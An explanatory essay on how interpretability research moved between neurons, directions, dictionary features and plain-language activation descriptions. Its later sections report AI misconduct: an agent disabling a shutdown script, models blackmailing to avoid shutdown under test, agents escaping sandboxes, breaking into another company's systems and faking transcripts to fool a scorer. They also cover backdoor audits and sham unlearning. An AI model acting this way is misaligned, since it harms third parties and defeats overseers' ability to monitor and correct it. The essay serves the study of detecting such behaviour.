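Weak activations matter even more. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. Another responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to people associated with him and to MAGA hats. Cammarata counts these weaker responses as extensions of a single function, and he acknowledges that the percentage depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as "one thing". His tools also made errors in the opposite direction. They labeled some of the Titanic neuron's activations unrelated, even though these came just before the word "boat",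 because the tool checked only the preceding text.

He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says he included a single percentage because early readers felt lost without one. In the small sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were something other than an arbitrary mixture. The figures are one researcher's rough summary and don't include the error rate that someone relying on a neuron's label would need.

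*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises criticisms collected by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to align AI with human interests, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), he also thinks that it uses the word "readable" too loosely.

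Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, although they sound incompatible. A person could know the main job of nearly every worker in a large company and still have no idea how the company reached a particular decision. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Potts's criticism was fair in October, when the public evidence about language models was mostly examples and estimates. The November technical paper had measurements that others could dispute in detail.

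### Removing weak activations and testing descriptions

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router sends every token to a few blocks of neurons, called experts, and one shared expert processes all tokens. The experts chosen for a token have a combined 4,096 neurons per layer. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 most strongly active of these neurons and set the other 92.2% to zero, leaving the shared expert unchanged. The model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%.

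A small rise in loss can mean a considerable drop in ability. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made this point about sparse autoencoders, which at the time could reduce a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth of the compute. As a rough illustration, suppose a model's loss is 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable because text is unpredictable, and the other 0.3 shrinks in proportion to training compute raised to the power −0.15. A 2.9% rise in total loss takes the avoidable part from 0.30 to 0.358. A model trained with under a third of the compute would do about as well.

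These numbers are invented, so the actual loss of ability may be smaller or larger. But Tigges and colleagues describe restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, where the gate and up inputs are both negative and the result is usually small. Cutting activations strictly by strength therefore seems to have harmed reasoning more than one would expect from the 2.9%.

They then asked what the strong activations do. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output across many passages, then grouped passages with similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for instance, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare second mode for tornadoes. By this definition, two inputs belong together if the network processes them the same way, even if a person would see no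 connection between them. The John neuron could pass this test, though it failed the older one.

Research agents, meaning language models that run their own experiments, wrote a description of each neuron. The researchers tested the descriptions in several ways.

- In the detection test, a judge model used the description to predict whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
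- In the simulation test, a model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with the predicted ones undid 73% of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off.
- In the synthesis test, a model wrote new text intended to excite the neuron. This text could activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result answers the 2021 BERT study well, because the description had to work on text outside any existing dataset. In that study, themes that seemed clear in one dataset disappeared in another. The result shows that the description covers some text that strongly activates the neuron, but it doesn't rule out that other text would too.

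The 95% is less impressive than it looks. If a neuron fires in 10 of every 1,000 passages and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage, those where it fires and those where it doesn't, the judge will flag 9 or 10 of the right passages and about 50 wrong ones. Random text is also easy to reject. A passage about another ship would test a Titanic description much harder than a recipe would.

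Simulation is a stricter test because it measures whether the predictions are good enough for the rest of the model to use. The 73% is a share of the most any simulation could have restored in this setting. If switching off a neuron did 10 units of damage and a perfect simulation of its strong activations could undo 8, a simulation based on the descriptions would undo about 5.8.

This applies mainly to activations in the top or bottom 3% of a neuron's range. Tigges and colleagues find that the stronger the activation, the more the model depends on it and the better a description predicts it. They also acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

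### Larger models and expert routing

These sparsity results come from one model. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, including 17 dense models (without experts) and six mixtures of experts. For each model, they measured how many of the most active neurons it had to keep for each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%.

| Dense family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
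|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size in all four families, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose. Explaining everything the model does on one token therefore requires examining more neurons in the larger model, even though it is sparser.

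The budget explains some of the growth. Larger models have lower losses, so a 2.9% budget is smaller in absolute terms for them, and the same difference in loss reflects a larger difference in ability. Fixing the budget in terms of equivalent training compute would make the comparison fairer.

The study also revises the main figure. When the shared expert is counted, the model that Tigges and colleagues tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. It needs only 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. That's still sparser than the largest Gemma.

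Routing may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sent only numbers to one expert, every neuron in that expert would look like a number detector, whatever its weights. To test for this, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens in two mixture-of-experts models using k-means, a standard method for clustering similar vectors, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model from the Goodfire study, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

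A neuron's label can be accurate even if it holds only for the tokens the router sends to that neuron, because the neuron never runs on others. But changing the router could make the label wrong. Researchers disagree about what determines routing. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) contrasts work that finds experts for particular domains with work that attributes routing mainly to the token itself and the geometry of the activations.

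### Shone and Dunlap's three answers

The shift away from neurons was based on three observations. Shone and Dunlap revisited each one by translating neurons' output vectors into words with the J-lens, which links directions in the residual stream to tokens.

The first objection was that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is reassuring for someone studying neurons on a single prompt, but it doesn't resolve the objection, because a neuron could still add unrelated concepts on different prompts.

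Second, earlier researchers had found that a concept's representation seemed to change from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Researchers can therefore compare a neuron in layer 10 with one in layer 20 that writes a similar vector, without a separate translation for each layer.

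The third objection, that facts are spread over many neurons, was correct. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still follow how the model recalled it.

The first of these answers depends on how accurate the J-lens is. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions add very noisy gradients to the average used to build the lens, and they offer an improved version that mostly discards those gradients. If noise hides a neuron's second concept, or if that concept lacks the single-token name the lens requires, a study based on the lens could undercount mixed outputs.

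### Neurons as detectors, steering vectors and audit tools

The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. It treats a neuron as a conditional steering vector, because a neuron adds the same vector each time, but only in contexts that activate it. A Claude agent or a simple search chose neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activated them most strongly, and their J-lens readings. This didn't require training a dictionary or labeling examples for each concept.

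The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered the models about as well as trained methods did. In AxBench, dictionary features had failed to match simple trained methods at either detection or steering. But AxBench used different tests, so these results don't show that neurons are better than dictionary features.

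The audits are probably the more useful result. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. They tested models in which researchers had deliberately created a hidden problem. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general, or subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and fine-tuning mostly seemed to reuse functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining.

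They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the more general methods seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor. Someone who tested such a model only by asking it questions could have judged it safe.

Neurons have a practical advantage in this kind of comparison because fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights but keeps the same neurons in the same places. An auditor can therefore match them one to one, whereas two separately trained dictionaries may differ even for the same model. The method requires access to the weights and to the base version. It may also work less well on problems that nobody planted, which may not be concentrated in the few neurons that changed most.

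### Were the neurons vindicated?

The new studies support neurons in different senses, and a neuron could pass one of these tests and fail another.

| Study | What counted in a neuron's favour | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Belonging to a small set that reproduces one choice of word | Dictionary features, with other neurons at their averages |
| Cammarata | One main job at each pole, judged mostly on strong activations | Ratings of older models |
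| Tigges and colleagues | Few modes, and a description that predicts strong activations | Random text and random directions |
| Shone and Dunlap | Writing one concept, or several related ones, at a time | The three older objections |
| inneratom-ai | Being one of few neurons needed on each token | Other models, with the remaining neurons at zero |

The studies used different tasks and different ways of replacing neurons, which explains how 200 neurons can be enough in one while the other needs 286,000. Choosing between "is" and "are" requires far less of a model than predicting arbitrary text, and replacing a neuron with its average removes less than replacing it with zero. Both counts depend on these choices, so neither is a general measure of the computation's size.

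In 2023, Bricken and colleagues tested whether one description could cover a neuron's activations from weakest to strongest, and the median neuron scored zero. The 2026 studies mostly set the weak activations aside because the model depends on them less. That is reasonable for explaining typical behaviour but riskier for ruling out rare behaviour, since thousands of weak activations can add up. Tigges and colleagues' own results also suggest that some of them matter for reasoning.

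The networks have also changed, and Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons and mixtures of experts may favour sparse, readable activations. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives a controlled example of how much design can matter. In a small model that kept only its most active neurons on each token, GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of neurons distinguished passages where a neuron was active from those where it was silent with an accuracy of 0.866, compared with 0.667 in an ordinary model of the same width. Guessing would score 0.5. The low ratings of 2023 may therefore have been largely accurate for the models they covered.

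Neurons are useful units of analysis in current models. They support compact circuits, and their strong activations usually have a short description. The claim that a neuron has one meaning over its whole range of activations still lacks support, and researchers have replaced it with an easier claim about what neurons do when they are strongly active. To find out how much of the improvement is real, someone could have the same raters assess neurons and dictionary features from one current model, across the full range of activations, using the best available explainer.

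The choice of text would still matter, because a neuron's description may be excellent on ordinary web text but fail on the unusual prompt that causes problematic behaviour. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire publications, points out that the field wanted to explain surprising behaviour in unexpected situations, and that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the results apply to their closed models.

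### What remains of directions and dictionary features

The new work on neurons still relies on directions. A neuron's output vector is a direction in the residual stream, and Shone and Dunlap interpret it with a tool that matches directions to words. The new studies don't contradict the earlier findings about truth or refusal, which concern the residual stream, where there are no neurons. The residual stream is also still the most likely place for superposition, as Linsefors argues. Where labelled examples exist, a trained classifier is still usually the better detector.

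Hewitt accepts that linear probes and adding steering vectors both work well in practice, but warns against assuming that a direction has one meaning at every strength. The same caution applies to neurons, because a neuron that is ten times as active adds the same vector at ten times the length. Hewitt's experiments used specially optimised vectors, so they don't show how often meaning changes with strength for the vectors that neurons add.

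Dictionary features are no longer needed to make circuits through MLP layers both small and readable, which was one of the main reasons for using them. Readable neurons in other models don't change the finding that most of the dictionary features tested in Claude 3 Sonnet had no close match among its neurons. An autoencoder can also find concepts that are spread over many neurons and that nobody had thought to look for, and it can be trained on the residual stream or on attention outputs. For MLP layers, however, Arora and colleagues now recommend comparing any new dictionary method with the neurons first.

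## What papers and laboratories record about dropped findings

An experiment can refute a claim about a neuron or a direction, but it can't explain why researchers stopped working on a claim that nobody had refuted. The evidence for that is in histories, surveys, citations, strategy statements, and companies' safety reports on new models. A citation shows that someone knew of a paper, but not that they relied on it or checked it. A strategy statement gives the reasons a team was willing to publish, usually after it had made its decision.

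Surveys show what their writers thought newcomers should learn, and they lag behind the research. Barez and colleagues published their survey in November 2026, the same month as two of the main studies on neurons. Only one heading in its long table of contents contains the word "neuron", and it is about polysemanticity. Induction heads have three case studies. A historian who counted headings would wrongly conclude that researchers had finished with neurons, when some were returning to them.

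A survey can also repeat a claim after later work has weakened it. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, says that attention weights give direct insight into how information flows between tokens, but cites nobody from the 2019 dispute over what attention weights explain. Naseem also describes induction heads as implementing in-context learning and credits sparse autoencoders with discovering features that have a single meaning. Experiments had already weakened both claims. So we can't tell whether a finding held up from whether it still appears in the literature.

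### One name, two communities

The fullest account of how older work dropped out of view is by Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*. They found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use:

1. research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network;
2. any research that describes a network's internals;
3. research by a particular community, which grew up around Chris Olah's circuits work and AI safety;
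4. any interpretability research at all.

The third meaning is about who did the work. Amnesic probing, the erasure test that Elazar and colleagues ran on BERT, is mechanistic in the first sense but not in the third, because its authors came from natural language processing (NLP). OpenAI's 2023 catalogue of neuron descriptions came from the mechanistic interpretability community, but its scores mostly measured correlation, so it fits the third sense better than the first. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) deliberately uses the name more broadly, to include the earlier work on language and vision.

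Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the split to the field's origins in image models. In 2020, "interpretability" in computer vision mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to a classification, and Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to set circuit analysis apart from them. Vision researchers had little reason to follow work on language. At one large machine-learning conference that year, over three times as many papers cited the main vision conference as cited any of the main NLP conferences. But NLP researchers were already studying neurons, probes and attention heads, and had held their own interpretability workshop since 2018, so there was already a literature on language models when Olah's former colleagues turned to them in 2021.

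Researchers later had to rediscover much of the literature on probes. In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers reported that many probes seemed to extract more information from random word vectors than from trained ones. In 2025, Heap and colleagues similarly found that dictionary features often scored as well in random networks as in trained ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe had already classed sparse autoencoders as a kind of unsupervised probe in 2024, and warned that many of the old criticisms of probes applied to them too.

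They are not neutral, since both came from the NLP side and Wiegreffe had co-written one of the 2019 papers on attention. They also sorted papers into communities by the lead authors' backgrounds, so what counts as a rediscovery depends partly on that sorting. Some of their evidence is easy to check, however. They name several popular tutorials whose reading on language models begins in 2021 or 2022. Someone who learned the subject from those tutorials would not have come across the probing controls, and so could not have rejected them.

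In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), Stephen Casper complained that AI safety researchers were reinventing and renaming ideas from elsewhere. One of his examples was superposition, which overlaps with older work on disentangled representations. Mueller and colleagues took a more constructive approach in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), arranging causal studies from different research communities by the unit researchers intervened on and asking which goals each unit suited. On that view, a change of unit may only reflect a change of goal, and it doesn't count against earlier findings.

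### What "feature" has meant

In ordinary statistics, a feature is an input variable, such as a house's floor area in a model of house prices. Interpretability researchers began using the word for things inside the network, and it has since acquired several meanings. Elhage and colleagues still defined it in terms of neurons in 2022, whereas Naseem uses it to mean a direction that corresponds to an interpretable concept. People who train dictionaries often mean a dictionary entry, whether or not that entry corresponds to anything.

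The table shows how four definitions apply to three cases: a direction that matches past tense but that later layers don't use, a dictionary entry that is active only when a car and a dog appear together, and the circle formed by the days of the week in some models.

| A "feature" is | Unused past-tense direction | Car-and-dog entry | Circle of weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direction matching a concept (Naseem) | Yes | Only if "car with dog" is a concept | No, it needs two dimensions |
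| Something that predicts a concept and affects what the model does with it (Barez and colleagues) | No | Only if it passes both tests | Yes, if the model computes with it |
| Any subspace of a representation (Joshi and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One entry in a trained dictionary | Only if the dictionary includes it | Yes | No, though several entries may cover it |

Because papers define "feature" differently, "the model has a feature for deception" can be true in one paper and false in another without any disagreement about the model. This also makes it hard to say whether an old finding has survived. If one team reports a past-tense feature, meaning a direction that a probe can read, and another team later shows that the model doesn't use that direction, the finding still holds under the first team's definition but is refuted under the one Barez and colleagues use.

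Joshi and colleagues want each study to name the exact quantity it estimates, such as how well a probe can decode past tense from a layer. A reader could then tell whether a later study tested the same thing.

### Why researchers left findings untested

People have suggested several reasons why findings disappear without being refuted. No one has run a controlled test of any of them, but some fit the record better than others.

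A change of architecture is the most obvious possible reason for dropping a finding. NLP researchers studied recurrent networks such as LSTMs until about 2018 and then moved to transformers, which don't contain the sentiment neuron found in the earlier kind of model. But architecture can't explain the move from neurons to dictionaries in 2023, because the transformers of that period still had ordinary MLP neurons. Nor does a new architecture always end interest in a finding. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives the example of state space models, which carry a running state forward instead of using the usual attention heads. Their designers used the discovery of induction heads to improve them. That finding was useful in a new architecture because it described a function, continuing a sequence that has occurred before, as well as the parts that performed it. A finding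 such as "Head 10 in layer 8 tracks direct objects" no longer applies when the model changes.

Shared tools explain the record better. Once somebody has trained a public set of dictionaries, a newcomer can use it with almost no effort, whereas repeating a neuron study from 2018 means rebuilding old software. Tools also determine what people can notice. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though one is magnetised and the other is not. Only someone with a magnet can tell them apart. Similarly, a researcher who sees a model only through dictionary entries has to change tools before checking a claim about neurons. This explains well why findings were neglected, but not how a particular tool became the standard one.

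The overlap between research groups matters more than their number. Sharkey and colleagues' 2025 list of open problems has authors from at least a dozen organisations. Three of them, Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai, also co-wrote Google DeepMind's statement of its new strategy later that year, and a fourth, Jack Lindsey, wrote Anthropic's strategy update in 2026. When so few people write both the agendas and the strategies, one person's change of mind can redirect a lot of work. Limited access to models adds to the effect, because nobody outside Anthropic can retest a dictionary feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

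The influence of prestige is harder to establish. A critic commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind statement, blamed a "genius worship culture" around Olah for the long dominance of one approach, but this is the opinion of someone who had been sceptical of that approach for years. The DeepMind team's admission of a strong bias towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques is better evidence, since it doesn't flatter them. Fame can also bring an old finding back. Nobody checked the car-and-dog circuit for six years, until Cammarata, one of its discoverers, returned to it. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

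Prestige probably affects which ideas get attention more than which ones survive, since the findings of prestigious researchers did not last the longest. Olah and his collaborators moved away from their own work on neurons, and Anthropic has since moved away from its own goal of complete decomposition.

The lack of reward for replication has the best direct evidence. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) advise researchers that less explored settings are more interesting. They think it is much easier to make a big difference by studying reasoning models than by studying sparse autoencoders. This is sensible advice for one researcher choosing a project, but if everyone follows it, nobody goes back to finish checking the previous topic.

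Most replications happen soon after a famous result. Nanda's team tested the J-lens on another company's model almost at once, and outsiders quickly retrained the sentiment neuron's classifier. Nobody checks findings after interest in them has faded. For example, nobody has replicated the 2019 finding of a direct-object head in BERT.

### The case for moving on quickly

One could argue that dropping findings is normal in a young science, because its instruments are poor and most of what they find isn't worth a second look. If a better instrument arrives every two years, a researcher who tries to settle every old question will spend a career on old models such as GPT-2. Another comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* quotes Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who thought a new approach wins acceptance by doing better than its rivals on a few problems that practitioners consider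 acute, and doesn't have to re-derive everything its predecessor found.

Kuhn's standard is useful because it requires a comparison. DeepMind's decision to give sparse autoencoders lower priority meets it fairly well, since the team had compared them with simpler methods on practical tasks. The earlier move from neurons to dictionaries meets it less well, because many researchers had given up on neurons based on a theory and a handful of examples before the 2023 ratings compared the two on readability.

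Hu and colleagues draw a comparison with neuroscience, which offers an example of a more careful change in the unit of analysis. Neuroscientists decoded the animal's task without the selective cells, which showed directly what the older unit of analysis missed, and they did not reject the findings about those cells. Donnelly and Roegiest did much the same when they deleted the sentiment neuron, but few later studies followed their example.

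The field is also older than it looks. Barez and colleagues begin their history in 1969, when Minsky and Papert worked out which functions certain networks could not represent. By 1992, researchers were extracting finite automata, which are simple rule-following machines, from trained recurrent networks, and this was recognisably a search for mechanisms. The field's youth may be a fair excuse for the experiments on language models since 2021, but it is a weaker excuse for neglecting 30 years of earlier questions.

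For most of the choices made between 2012 and 2023, nobody recorded the reasons at the time, which makes these cases harder to judge. In *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, elsiejang1 proposes that philosophers work alongside researchers and write the field's history as it happens. Her example is Lee Sharkey's Kuhnian analysis of mechanistic interpretability.

### Two laboratories change their strategy

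DeepMind recorded its reasons in unusual detail. Nanda and colleagues write that they spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged their progress by how accurately a dictionary could rebuild activations and how few active entries it needed. They found ways to improve those numbers but couldn't say what the improvements meant, or how low the error had to be for any given purpose. In the first six months after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, they felt they had learned little about whether dictionaries could make any activation readable.

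The team now starts from a proxy task, a measurable problem on a current model that stands in for a goal they care about in future ones. For example, one group trains a model to have a hidden goal, and another group tries to discover it. Researchers are supposed to try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team found the cause by reading its reasoning, without needing to examine its internals. The model was confused by conflicting instructions, and it always complied once the prompt made clear that the shutdown came first.

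The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority because they judged that the results didn't justify so much of the field's effort. They still recommend the method for finding things nobody had thought to look for, and they can't rule out that complete reverse engineering would succeed with more time. Citing their statement as a refutation would therefore misrepresent it.

The team holds projects on toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because these models' quirks may not generalise. That is reasonable, but the standard will still affect which findings get tested. Researchers found the indirect-object circuit and the neurons for comparing years in GPT-2 small, and fewer people will now have a reason to go back to either.

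Some readers objected to the whole approach. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, and would have failed any test that required them to be useful within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes in small steps. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more specifically that when interpretability has to compete with methods that never look inside the model, the findings that survive are those that beat these methods, which may not be the ones that explained the most. A true finding with no immediate use would then disappear without anyone having shown it to be false.

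DeepMind's team partly guards against this by allowing a correct prediction to serve as the proxy task. For instance, if a single direction controls refusal, erasing it should stop a model from refusing, and anyone can check that. They say Lindsey's team at Anthropic works differently, exploring freely and using objective tasks mainly at the end. They attribute some of the Anthropic team's success to good taste and some to being among the first people to look inside each new model.

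Anthropic's change came a year later, for different reasons. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey emphasises new needs. Companies have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch problems, and this is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so someone has to work out why afterwards. The team now concentrates on monitoring misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, along with some basic science.

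Meanwhile, OpenAI's researchers were training weight-sparse models in the hope of understanding whole circuits, and Bushnaq and colleagues continued to decompose weights in 2026. The two strategy statements therefore show the choices of two influential teams, not a conclusion shared by the field.

### The units that auditors used

An audit is a better guide than a strategy statement to what researchers trust under pressure, because auditors have a deadline and a real model to examine. Anthropic's auditors used a direction when they examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on existing tests, but it was also very good at recognising that it was being tested. Lindsey's team made a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it to make the model less inclined to think it was in a test. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose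 to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector, despite years of work on them.

The 8% blackmail rate with steering is a strong reason to distrust the 0% rate without it, but it doesn't measure how Sonnet 4.5 behaves in ordinary use. Steering with any of several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests, but some of these vectors did not lead it to attempt blackmail. The result therefore depends on which vector the auditors choose, and steering can also have side effects.

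Dictionary features remained in use too. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes an audit in which several features seemed to represent desperation. The test scenario gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a chance to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Steering with one of the features made it blackmail the person, while the others had no effect. The auditors couldn't have picked the right feature from its label.

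When researchers asked Claude the colour of grass, two transcoder features were active on the word "green". Both had similar top examples and made similar output words more likely. Suppressing the first did nothing, but suppressing the second changed the answer to "Red". The first feature turned out to represent green as a colour code in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

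The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five lookalike features. Only one feature in each group affected the answer, and the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On their scale, 0 means the right feature always came first, and guessing would average 0.5.

| What Opus saw about each feature | Average rank of the right one |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and favoured output words | 0.446 |
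| Top examples and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Top examples, the basis for most labels since 2012, were barely better than guessing here. The test used only ten groups, all chosen to be hard, so the results are weak evidence about features in general. But an auditor choosing among five entries for desperation faces the same kind of hard case.

Researchers also still study attention heads. In May 2026, RSS Parrot's feed of Anthropic's interpretability posts, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, listed a new tool for visualising them. A month earlier, Anthropic's team had reported that representations of emotion concepts influenced what Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote.

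### Descriptions in plain language

The newest tools don't use a list of units. In December 2025, according to the same feed, Anthropic released Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe an activation without being asked a question.

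Their method has the outline of a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of text in place of the list of active entries. One model, the verbaliser V, turns an activation x into text, and a second, the reconstructor R, has to rebuild the activation from the text alone:

t = V(x)

x̂ = R(t)

Both models begin as copies of the model under study, and training rewards them for making ‖x − x̂‖² small. Because one word can't be gradually changed into another, the researchers use reinforcement learning, which tries out descriptions and reinforces those that lead to good reconstructions.

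The unit of analysis is now the whole residual-stream vector at one token position, so researchers don't have to decide how to divide it into parts. A verbaliser describes the vector in sentences, which can express relations that a list of concepts leaves out. But the reader can't tell which part of the vector produced which part of the description. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises this objection and adds that the verbaliser might make up the thoughts that a monitor is looking for.

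Training discourages descriptions that contain nothing true about the activation, because they won't help the reconstructor. But it doesn't check each statement. If an activation encodes that the user is a nurse and the text calls the user a tired nurse, the reconstructor may need only "nurse", while "tired" is a plausible guess that doesn't make the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions for being faithful or even readable. They still found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tried.

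Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods. In a separate benchmark, automated auditors investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Auditors with access to the method's descriptions did better than those without, and could succeed even when they couldn't see the model's training data. These descriptions have proved useful for finding leads, but the leads need to be confirmed with other methods, most of which work with the older units.

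### An incident without any internal evidence

Published audits may give too favourable a picture, since laboratories choose which ones to write about. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched the reports on the incident for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of them in the 91 pages by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, or in OpenAI's 51 pages.

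Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked for ways to fake or delete the transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small-scale faking in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out better attempts it had missed.

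METR recorded that its investigators could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. This is a simpler explanation for the silence about activations than a failure of interpretability. Henry concludes that nobody read the model's internals, which leaves open what they would have found. The tools might not have helped much, since the incident involved long chains of reasoning and agents acting in complex environments, and DeepMind's team had warned in 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with both.

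### The hope of a complete list

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues hoped for a complete list of concepts that could be used to rule out deception, a much more ambitious goal than finding leads. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still listed real-time monitoring for unsafe thinking among the field's aims, though a monitor can be useful without a complete list.

None of the audits described here used a complete list of a model's concepts to rule anything out. Nobody has ever had such a list, so the hope of using one this way remains mostly untested. Experiments have refuted the idea that a large enough autoencoder would find the model's one true set of concepts, which was one route to a complete list. Nanda and colleagues see no sign that the error in dictionaries is going away, and Anthropic has given full decomposition lower priority.

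The tools that replaced it are much better at finding a problem than at showing that there isn't one. Suppose that a verbaliser mentions a belief in only one of every 20 activations that contain it. If the belief is present in 100 of the activations an auditor reads, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

If it is present in three, the chance is about 14%. A weak tool can therefore detect a habit, but it will usually miss a plan that a model represents only briefly.

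Companies still have to say how dangerous their models are, and they can't yet base the answer on a list of what the models contain. Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.
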